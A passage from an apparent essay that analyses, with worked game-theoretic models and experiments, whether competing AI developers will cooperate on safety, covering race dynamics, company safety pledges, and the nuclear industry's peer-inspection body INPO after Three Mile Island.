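Greater exposure makes a developer slightly less inclined to take care itself, because the value of its own care falls from 8.0 to 7.4 if its rivals are careful and to 5.2 if they aren't. The value to it of a rival's care rises from zero to 7.4. At s = 1, a developer has exactly as much reason to worry about each of its four competitors' laboratories as about its own. If it were already careful and the other four were not, making all four careful would be worth 26.1 to it.

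I think the most important thing to understand about a community of fate is that sharing a fate with rivals is mainly a reason to police them, and not much of a reason to behave better oneself. Without shared exposure there would be nothing to free-ride on, because one developer's care would do nothing for the others. The last column therefore starts at 8.0, which is what care is worth to a developer acting alone.

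A developer's incentive to police its rivals depends on the actual size of s. At 0.1, the higher of the two estimates for Japanese utilities after Fukushima, a rival's care is worth only 0.7 to a developer, which wouldn't justify much inspection.

Policing is also open to free-riding. Suppose that at s = 1 it costs 10 a year to inspect one careless developer and make it careful. That is worth 7.4 to each of the other four, or 29.5 altogether, so as a group they should do it. But none of them would pay the 10 alone, and each would prefer that the other three split the bill. Competitors therefore need a way to share the cost of inspection before they can benefit from their common interest in it.

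### If the game repeats

The five developers would face the same choice again next year, and Askell and colleagues point out that collective action problems are generally easier to solve when they repeat. With care at 20, a developer that stops paying while the others continue saves 12.6 in the first year. If the others then stop too, it is 11.3 worse off in every later year than if all had kept paying. Two such years would outweigh the first year's saving, as long as the developer cares about later years nearly as much as the first.

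I am not convinced that this would work well for AI catastrophes. The others first have to notice that someone has stopped paying, and they can't learn that quickly from the accident record. In this example, a careless developer gets through nine years in ten without causing a catastrophe and a careful one gets through forty-nine in fifty, so a year without a catastrophe is likely for either.

The threat of retaliation in the model is also hard to believe, because the only way to punish a careless competitor is to become careless oneself, which raises the danger to everyone, including the punisher. Airlines can refuse a competitor's luggage without making their own planes less safe. Developers would need a similar punishment, such as excluding the offender from a shared service or a joint insurance scheme. Even then, retaliation might be impossible after a severe enough catastrophe.

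### Losses outside the industry

The figures above include only the developers' losses. Suppose the rest of society also loses 10,000 in a catastrophe. With s = 1, the total loss is 10,000 plus 100 for each of the five developers, or 10,500. If all five take care, the chance of a catastrophe falls by 31.3 percentage points, which reduces the expected total loss by about 3,291 a year. Divided among the five, that is about 658 each.

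| Who decides | Highest cost of care worth paying, per developer |
|---|---|
| One developer, with careless rivals | 5.2 |
| One developer, with careful rivals | 7.4 |
| All five developers together | 31.3 |
| Society as a whole | 658 |

So even if the developers stopped free-riding entirely, they would turn down a safety measure costing 32 each that was worth twenty times as much to the public. They could inspect one another honestly, punish every violation and publish the results, but the standard they enforced would still be far too low.

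The outside loss of 10,000 is arbitrary, and the size of the gap depends on it entirely. If the public lost only as much as the five developers did together, society's figure would be 62.7, twice the industry's. Three Mile Island hurt the industry more than the public, so it may have been closer to that case, or even beyond it. An industry that cooperates to prevent accidents of that kind does most of what the public would want. For a disaster that kills many people, the industry's interest in prevention could be a small fraction of everyone else's.

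A company's own loss is also limited. Askell and colleagues note that if a company cannot lose more than it is able to pay, it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. In the model, L might already be everything the developer has. A catastrophe ten times as deadly would then do ten times as much harm to the public without increasing the developer's loss.

Kunreuther and Heal discuss two separate reasons for regulation. When firms are stuck in a coordination game, a rule that makes them all take precautions leaves every firm better off, so firms might ask for it. When outsiders bear much of the loss, as when a building collapses and disrupts the local economy, a rule may be justified even though the owners would rather not have it. Developers in the second position would have reason to lobby against strict rules, and their opposition could be both well organised and sincere.

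### Experiments with a shared disaster

Real people don't always behave like the developers in the model. Economists and psychologists have tested this by giving groups of players money and telling them they will lose much of it unless the group together pays enough to prevent a disaster.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld et al., 2008) describes an early experiment in which players contributed to a common fund over several rounds. If the fund fell short of a known target, they risked losing whatever they had kept. When that risk was 90 percent, only about half of the groups reached the target, although everyone stood to gain from reaching it. When the risk was much lower, the groups generally failed.

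Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate and varied what they knew. The participants were 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost about €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

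When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of the 20 groups avoided disaster. These included all ten groups for which the size of the loss was uncertain (anything from €10 to €20). In the other 20 groups, the threshold was uncertain and could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and all of them failed. Sixteen bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of disaster, which then occurred.

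The prices explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the other nine players have bought their shares, the tenth can save €5 by leaving out the expensive chips, but then loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets the usual 5 cents, but an expensive chip costs €1. The group gains €2 from the chip, so each player is better off if someone else buys it.

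Players were also less likely to keep their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. When it was known, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, 82 percent of players in one version and 75 percent in the other bought fewer than they had pledged, even though they had proposed higher targets for the group. This is relevant to interpreting an industry's public commitments, because the groups that failed had ambitious joint targets.

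Even a little uncertainty about the threshold for disaster can undermine cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, narrowed the range of possible thresholds step by step. No group avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, and 40 percent did when it lay between 145 and 155, according to the account of the results in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025).

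AI developers are nowhere near that level of precision. Nobody can name an amount of safety work that would be enough, and there may be no such amount. The five-developer model has no threshold, since each developer's care only lowers the odds of a catastrophe. This makes the model much closer to the experiments in which cooperation collapsed.

Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether a warning partway through the game could help groups raise enough money. Their 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds, with $40 each. When the players knew they needed $120, 90 percent of the groups raised it. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 percent raised $120, the average value. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, and 70 percent of those reached $120. With a vaguer warning that it lay between $84 and $156, 40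 percent did. There were only ten groups in each condition, and even the precise warning did not significantly increase the share that reached $120, though contributions rose significantly after it. For AI, this is at best a weak reason to hope that good tests of dangerous capabilities could help developers cooperate as well as inform them.

The same experiment provides some evidence against the more pessimistic reading of the model. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that, under uncertainty, purely self-interested players would contribute about $11 per group. The players actually contributed $101, and most of the groups that failed fell short by a modest margin. Managers may also cooperate more than the theory predicts, although they have shareholders to answer to.

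The problem is also harder in AI than in these games, where the money goes into one pot and a generous player can make up for a mean one. A careful developer can't make up for a careless one this way, because once it has cut its own risk to 2 percent, it can remove little more, and the careless developer's 10 percent remains.

Experiencing a disaster seems to reduce free-riding. In *Experimental Evidence on Cooperative Protection Against Stochastic Losses* (Köke, Lange and Nicklisch, 2016), groups of four played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation reduced either the chance of a loss or its size. Players who had not been cooperating were more likely to start after a loss had occurred. That fits how the nuclear operators behaved after Three Mile Island.

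### Testing the five factors

A community of fate seems at first to affect only "Shared Downside", the last of Askell and colleagues' five conditions for cooperation. We can use the model to check whether this is true.

Askell and colleagues set out the choice as a game between two companies. Each forms a view of how likely the other is to cooperate (call this trust) and compares the average results of cooperating and not cooperating. A company cooperates if

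trust × both + (1 − trust) × alone > trust × cheat + (1 − trust) × neither

where "both" is its payoff if both cooperate, "alone" its payoff if only it does, "cheat" its payoff if only the other does, and "neither" its payoff if nobody does. Their five factors are the five quantities in this formula. Cooperation becomes more likely as trust, "both" or "alone" goes up, and as "cheat" or "neither" goes down.

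The five-developer model fits this formula if a developer's four rivals are treated as a single party that either all take care or all don't. When care costs 6, a developer takes care if it thinks there is at least a 35 percent chance that the others will. When care costs 7, it needs to be at least 82 percent sure, and at 20 no amount of trust is enough. Trust, the first factor, therefore decides whether a developer takes care within a narrow range of costs, but has no effect above that range.

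In "Shared Downside", the formula favours cooperation if only "neither" gets worse, but shared exposure changes the other payoffs too. When care costs 20, raising s from 0 to 1 makes "neither" worse by 31.0 and "alone" worse by 33.7, because the lone careful developer now suffers its rivals' catastrophes as well as paying for safety. Shared exposure therefore increases the pressure to cooperate, but it increases the penalty for cooperating alone slightly more.

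*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper by Askell and colleagues, describes their third factor, "Low Exposure", as limiting the harm that a company expects if another doesn't cooperate. Its example is a European rule that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder. A manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that didn't, since the other couldn't sell its products in the European Union. Companies in a community of fate do well on the fifth factor but badly on the third, in both cases because a competitor's carelessness can ruin them.

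The summary's example of a shared downside is the joint inspection body that nuclear operators founded after Three Mile Island. It is a good example of what exposure can do, but the operators created a way to check *each other*, as one would expect from the model. That is different from each operator independently choosing to be more careful because the others might have an accident.

A larger loss can make a developer more careful, but only if the loss comes from its own catastrophe. If L were 400 instead of 100, care would be worth at least 21 to a developer even if its four rivals were careless. At a cost of 20, all five would then take care, but not because of their shared exposure.

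A shared loss does work as Askell and colleagues suggest when a company can avert it by cooperating. The known threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment created such a loss, because each player's fair share decided whether the whole group lost. A government could do the same for AI developers by promising strict regulation unless every leading developer met a stated safety standard by a stated date. Each developer would then know that its own refusal would trigger the rules for all of them. A developer that expected to do well under strict rules might refuse anyway.

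## What a race changes

So far the five developers have had nothing to win. Suppose now that the first to build some very capable system earns a prize of 300. A catastrophe still costs each developer 100, whoever causes it, and it also destroys the prize. Each developer's chance of causing one is still 2 percent with care and 10 percent without. Care no longer costs money, and its only drawback is that it slows a developer down.

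If all five are careful, each has a 20 percent chance of coming first, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent. Each developer therefore expects

0.904 × 0.20 × 300 − 0.096 × 100 = 44.6

Now one developer drops its safety work. This raises its own chance of winning to 25 percent, but lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to 83.0 percent. It expects

0.830 × 0.25 × 300 − 0.170 × 100 = 45.3

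so it is slightly better off careless. Each of the other four falls from 44.6 to 29.7. The careless developer has gained less than 1 and cost its rivals about 60 between them.

If carelessness had raised the developer's chance of winning to only 24 percent, it would have expected 42.8 and stayed careful. The next table shows the outcome for the industry, assuming that carelessness speeds up every developer by the same factor.

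| A lone careless developer's chance of winning | What it expects | Where the five end up |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 42.8 | All careful, expecting 44.6 each |
| 25% | 45.3 | Three careless, expecting 16.7 each, and two careful, expecting 5.0 each |
| 26% | 47.8 | All careless, expecting −5.5 each |

At 25 percent the last two developers don't follow, because speeding up gains a firm less when most of its rivals have already done it. At 26 percent each developer does best by being careless whatever the others do, and all five end up worse off than if none had entered the race. So raising the speed advantage by two percentage points turns a careful industry into a reckless one. I doubt any real developer could estimate its own advantage that precisely.

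The larger the prize, the smaller the advantage needed to make carelessness worthwhile. With a prize of 300, carelessness is worthwhile once it adds about 4.7 percentage points to the chance of winning. The threshold is 10.7 points with a prize of 100 and 2.7 points with a prize of 1,000. It never falls below 1.8 points, however large the prize, because carelessness also raises the chance that there will be no prize to win.

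### Numbers, enmity and secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its system first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

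A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. A rival's success is therefore as good as its own for a team with no enmity, and as bad as a disaster for a team with an enmity of 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is

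1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. A large µ, which means that skill counts for more than cutting corners, reduces it. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to the case where µ is 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
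| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A disaster is equally bad for every team in this model, so the teams are a community of fate. Enmity undermines their shared interest in avoiding one, because a team that sees a rival's success as nearly as bad as a disaster has little to gain by being careful.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. There are exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce the danger slightly because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. Making every team's capability public can also be safer than each team knowing only its own, if skill matters little (low µ) and enmity is low.

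People seem to behave somewhat like these teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a stylised AI race responded to what their opponent had just done and to their own position, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

### Whether a bigger catastrophe slows the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a worse catastrophe doesn't make racers more careful. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. The first to succeed takes everything, and a failure ruins both. A player that waits suffers the same catastrophe if its rival deploys and fails, so the harm counts against both deploying and waiting and cancels out. As a result,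 players deploy under some conditions even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this set of conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead anyway. In the five-developer race, the danger from rivals also cancels out, but the 8 percentage points that a developer adds through its own carelessness do not. If each developer's loss from a catastrophe were 400 instead of 100, carelessness would have to raise its chance of winning by 13.6 points, instead of 4.7, to be worthwhile. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

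Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that danger can restrain a race. Their two firms can speed up, pause and resume at any time, and each sees what the other is doing. Safety research advances at a steady fraction g of the firms' top speed. While the leading firm is ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If h is the effective rate of disaster when both race, there are three cases:

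- when h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not;
- when h is between that and (1 − g)α, both are stable;
- when h is higher still, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle case is a coordination game, and a firm can't escape a race by slowing down on its own. In one example of this case, the leader could slow to the pace of safety research while its rival keeps racing, then race again when the rival catches up. It would earn 1.5 percent less than by racing throughout, so it doesn't slow down.

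Tan's model differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in what happens to the loser. In Tan's model the loser gets almost nothing, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's the trailing firm still earns profits that a disaster would destroy. The AI market in 2026, where several developers sell similar systems at once, looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. But developers act on what they expect, so one that believes the first company to build AGI will leave its rivals with almost nothing already has the incentives in Tan's model.

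The two-firm model also complicates the finding about secrecy. When firms can hide new systems for a while before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain in the middle case, and it collapses if they can hide them for long enough. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and their knowledge of each other makes the threat of a response credible. Openness about progress therefore looks dangerous unless developers can respond to what they learn.

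### How much of the danger comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the incentive created by the prize from ordinary neglect of harm to rivals. In Gan's model, three developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them wipes out all three. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

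| | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, compared with 69 under a common rule. But the share attributed to the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If each developer first counts the full danger its own research creates, while still competing for the prize, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize then accounts for much less of the reduction. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 percent of the 69-point reduction to the prize. That share is 44 percent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

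These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would devote half their computing to capability. The comparison between one developer's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the individual numbers. If one of the three slows to the common pace, the others reduce the share of computing they devote to capability only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve.

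Safety work is also less effective during a race. In Gan's model, when every developer has to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety instead of 5 percent, developers respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent. If they also kept to a common pace, it would be 4 percent.

More competitors make matters worse in most of these models. In Gan's main version, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed rather than safety. It also identifies a market size above which firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off, much like the five developers at −5.5.

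### Developers that disagree about the danger

These developers all agree on the odds of a catastrophe, unlike real ones. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, in which the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent and a tenth put it at 25 percent or more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk of an AI catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put it above 50 percent.

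A much smaller disagreement can start a race. In the earlier case where carelessness raises a developer's chance of winning to 24 percent, all five stay careful. Suppose one of them comes to believe that a careless developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, rather than 10. It now expects a payoff of 50.7 from being careless and 44.6 from being careful, so it stops being careful. It would do the same at any estimate below about 8.8 percent. It need not be greedier than the others or wish them any harm. If the true figure is 10 percent, its mistake lowers each of the others' expected payoffs by about 14.

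LaCroix and Mohseni build this into their model through perceived danger. Each member of a group can give up something to follow a safety norm. If too few do, everyone in the group may lose part of what they have, and people gradually copy whoever is doing better. Cooperation spreads more easily when members have to give up less and when fewer of them need to join in. It also depends on the perceived chance of the loss multiplied by its perceived size, so a 1 percent chance of losing everything motivates people as much as a 10 percent chance of losing a tenth.

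LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. This advice seems risky in an industry whose members can check each other's claims. A developer that thinks the risk is low and catches a competitor exaggerating it will trust the next warning less, and may suspect that the competitor wants a slowdown for commercial reasons. A developer that thinks the catastrophe is imaginary will see only the cost of preventing it.

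### The most optimistic developer decides

Sharing a goal does not solve this problem, because the unilateralist's curse remains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

The curse can arise even when every developer's estimate is unbiased. Suppose that releasing a system would be harmful, with a value of −1, and that five developers each estimate that value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each has a 16 percent chance of concluding that release would do good, and the chance that at least one does is 58 percent. The five estimates are correct on average, but the highest of them averages about +0.16. A developer that releases the system has therefore typically made an unusually large error.

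If the five put the release to a majority vote and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about 3 percent. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they may make the same mistakes, and a vote would then help less. AI Safety Fundamentals, in an undated introduction to AI governance, adds that overconfidence is especially likely when the arguments for danger are complex and concern catastrophes that have never happened.

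### When a rival will build it anyway

If humanity went extinct, the people who run AI companies would die too, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than any loss of profit. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that if something constrained competition, developers' wish to survive might be nearly enough to make them invest sufficiently in safety. Without that constraint, fear of death can also give them a reason to race.

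A developer that cares only about avoiding a catastrophe may decide to enter the field or stay out, depending on its guess about what another company would do. In a hypothetical field of four careless companies, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 34.4 percent. If the developer joins and is careful, the chance rises to 35.7 percent, so it should stay out. But if it believes that a fifth careless company will otherwise take its place, staying out means a chance of 41.0 percent, and it should join. A founder who wants to build AI anyway has an obvious motive to guess that a worse company would fill the gap.

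Elon Musk, the head of xAI, has described reasoning of this kind. Friedman quotes him as saying that he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not," and then decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

Friedman calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but Musk's words fit a coordination game at least as well. If he races only because others will, reliable proof that they would hold back could change his mind. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the usual label. But Musk may have other reasons to race, and a developer that also wants the rewards of winning might keep going even with proof of its rivals' restraint.

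### What companies have promised

Companies have written similar reasoning into their policies. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

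Gan's model offers some support for this, since one developer's pause achieves much less than a common rule. But in that model a single developer's pause still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, so it is hard to call pointless. The condition would also work badly as a rule for the whole industry. At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if all five developers adopted it, four of them would never have to pause, and in a close race none of the five would.

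OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company commits to confirming first that the risks have changed and to acknowledging the adjustment publicly. Fudenberg and Koh show how a conditional policy can support restraint when each firm holds back as long as the other does and both know that a departure will start a race. OpenAI's clause could deter a rival in this way only if the rival would mind OpenAI relaxing its safeguards, and a rival that thinks the danger is exaggerated would not mind.

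OpenAI's 2018 charter goes much further, promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This amounts to promising zero enmity towards such a project, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with zero enmity take no risks. But OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was both safe and close to winning when OpenAI had the most to gain from deciding otherwise.

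## Inspection by rivals: the nuclear power industry after Three Mile Island

Companies usually judge for themselves whether they have kept promises like these. After Three Mile Island, the companies that ran America's reactors let one another do some of this judging, through an inspection body they founded. It still operates, and people who hope AI developers will police each other often cite it.

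### The accident

On 28 March 1979, a set of water pumps failed at the plant's second reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. An indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the reactor held too much water, when it held too little, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted.

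The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and they realised in time. The industry had no reliable way to pass on what one utility had learned, and no clear warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

A commission appointed by President Carter concluded that obeying federal rules was not enough to make a plant safe. It advised the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so.

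Utilities had a lot of money at risk. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former head of INPO, counts 237 plants that utilities ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 that they cancelled, though the accident was not the only reason for the cancellations. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that they were hostages of one another.

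### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to evaluate each plant. According to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012), the team examines how well the staff know and do their jobs, the condition of the equipment, the quality of the procedures, and the effectiveness of the managers. GAO found that each plant was evaluated about every 17 months. By 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 evaluations, an average of over 16 per plant, or one about every two years since 1980.

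INPO deliberately sets its standards higher than those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Utilities help write INPO's standards, but INPO has the final say, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO sets objectives and leaves each utility to decide how to meet them.

At the end of an evaluation, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive with the plant's managers in the room. In the 1980s INPO also gave each plant it evaluated an overall rating from 1 (the best) to 5, and the chief executives learned each other's ratings at a closed session of INPO's annual conference. One chief executive, whom Taylor and Wolak quote from Rees's book, said that INPO's president would put the names of the top-rated utilities on a screen and praise them, then work down the list to the fours and fives,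 whose problems the group discussed frankly. Seeing the list, he said, "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs." He called the method management by embarrassment, and thought it worked because people who reach the top of a large utility hate to look bad in front of their peers.

INPO's founders first wanted a board of outsiders to make the organisation independent, but they dropped the idea because utilities might not have respected such a board. Its members have instead been chief executives of nuclear utilities, who therefore oversee the organisation whose ratings they receive.

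INPO originally sent its evaluation reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found them carefully diplomatic, because the chief executives were nervous about what might happen if a blunt report got out. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis says this made its inspectors and the utilities more candid with each other.

INPO also runs a warning system to deal with the failure that preceded the 1979 accident. Its staff study faults and mishaps at every plant, pick out those that could happen elsewhere, and alert the other utilities.

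All the utilities fund INPO, so they share the cost of inspecting a careless rival. INPO's evaluations can reveal carelessness long before an accident does, and chief executives can shame a colleague without making their own plants less safe. It is harder to say what INPO can do about a colleague who feels no shame.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two-reactor Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, ignored INPO for about three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this in a confidential letter in January 1988 to the chairman of a committee of the company's board. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC, and it later became public.

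After an evaluation in December 1984, INPO told the company's leaders that the plant was getting worse. Managers were unwilling to confront staff who did poor work, partly because they expected their superiors to overrule them. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. The company's leaders were so defensive at the meeting afterwards that Pate wrote the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 he met the two top executives privately, and in May he wrote again. That October the plant's rating improved slightly, to a 4.

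On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. INPO had complained about weak supervision more than two years earlier, but nothing in Pate's account suggests that its inspectors had caught anyone asleep. Operators presumably stayed awake when inspectors were in the control room. Six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional, reported the sleeping to the utility's managers and, when that did no good, to the NRC.

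The chief executive then asked INPO to form a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the plant's recovery. Both INPO and the panel thought the trouble began at head office, but the company continued to blame the plant. In September 1987 INPO again gave Peach Bottom a rating of 5. When the INPO team presented its findings the following month, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

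In December, Pate also had to argue at length before the chief operating officer let him see the company's interviews about the sleeping. The interviews and related papers made a stack about seven inches thick. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, while nobody at head office seemed to have faced any consequences. He wanted copies to go to every director, the other utilities that owned part of the plant, the industry's insurer and the chairman of the NRC.

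Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January and resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Taylor and Wolak, who follow Rees's account, say the board pushed the company's top managers into "early retirement" and their successors carried out INPO's reforms. The NRC eventually let the plant reopen. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's shutdown costs at about $250 million. Nearly all of that was for replacement electricity and work on the plant, but it also included the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

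INPO's ratings, letters and private meetings had achieved little while the reactors were running. Pate's pressure worked after they were shut down, because the company then needed the NRC's permission to restart them. But the NRC's order alone might not have been enough. The company's first recovery plan dealt mainly with the operators, and Pate had warned the directors that it might well satisfy the NRC without producing lasting change. The NRC also blamed head office, but INPO had found the same problems in four evaluations and could show the board how long the executives had known about them.

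Pate took his criticism to a wider group each time the company ignored it. He began with the executives, then went to the directors, and finally asked for copies to go to the insurer, the co-owners and the NRC. Confidentiality made INPO's ordinary reports candid, and INPO could threaten a stubborn company with the loss of it.

### Whether the plants became safer

American reactors ran better in the decades after 1979. A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it generates in a year as a share of what it could generate running constantly at full power. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner normally keeps it going whenever possible, and a low capacity factor usually means it has spent a lot of time out of service. Taylor and Wolak report that the average for American plants rose from below 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010. However, capacity factor measures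 reliability more than safety, and the rise began before INPO existed.

Unplanned outages are a somewhat better guide to safety, because they show how often something goes wrong while a reactor is running. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which estimated the chance at any given moment that a reactor that had so far run without an unplanned outage would have one. That risk was already falling as plants gained experience. It fell faster after Three Mile Island, and it fell most at the plants that had been worst.

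Pressure from INPO on the worst plants would explain that pattern, but so would pressure from the NRC. Some of those plants had probably just been unlucky before 1979 and would have moved closer to the average anyway.

By early 2012, when Taylor and Wolak wrote, the United States had gone nearly 33 years without another major reactor accident. If the risk of one had stayed at 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through 33 years without one would still have been about 18 percent. The clean record is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that the plants became much safer.

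It is even harder to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. It inspected every American plant, so there are no uninspected plants to compare them with. The NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, and a research institute funded by the utilities developed standard safety guidelines and better ways to detect ageing parts. Weaker operators sold their plants or merged with stronger ones. Some states began to reward utilities for keeping their reactors running. In California, for example, a 1988 agreement fixed the price of electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation was profitable. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, credits the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC and INPO together.

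INPO may also have replaced some government inspection, in which case its own inspections added less to safety than they appear to. In 1982 the NRC cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work, although GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations.

### The regulator as backstop

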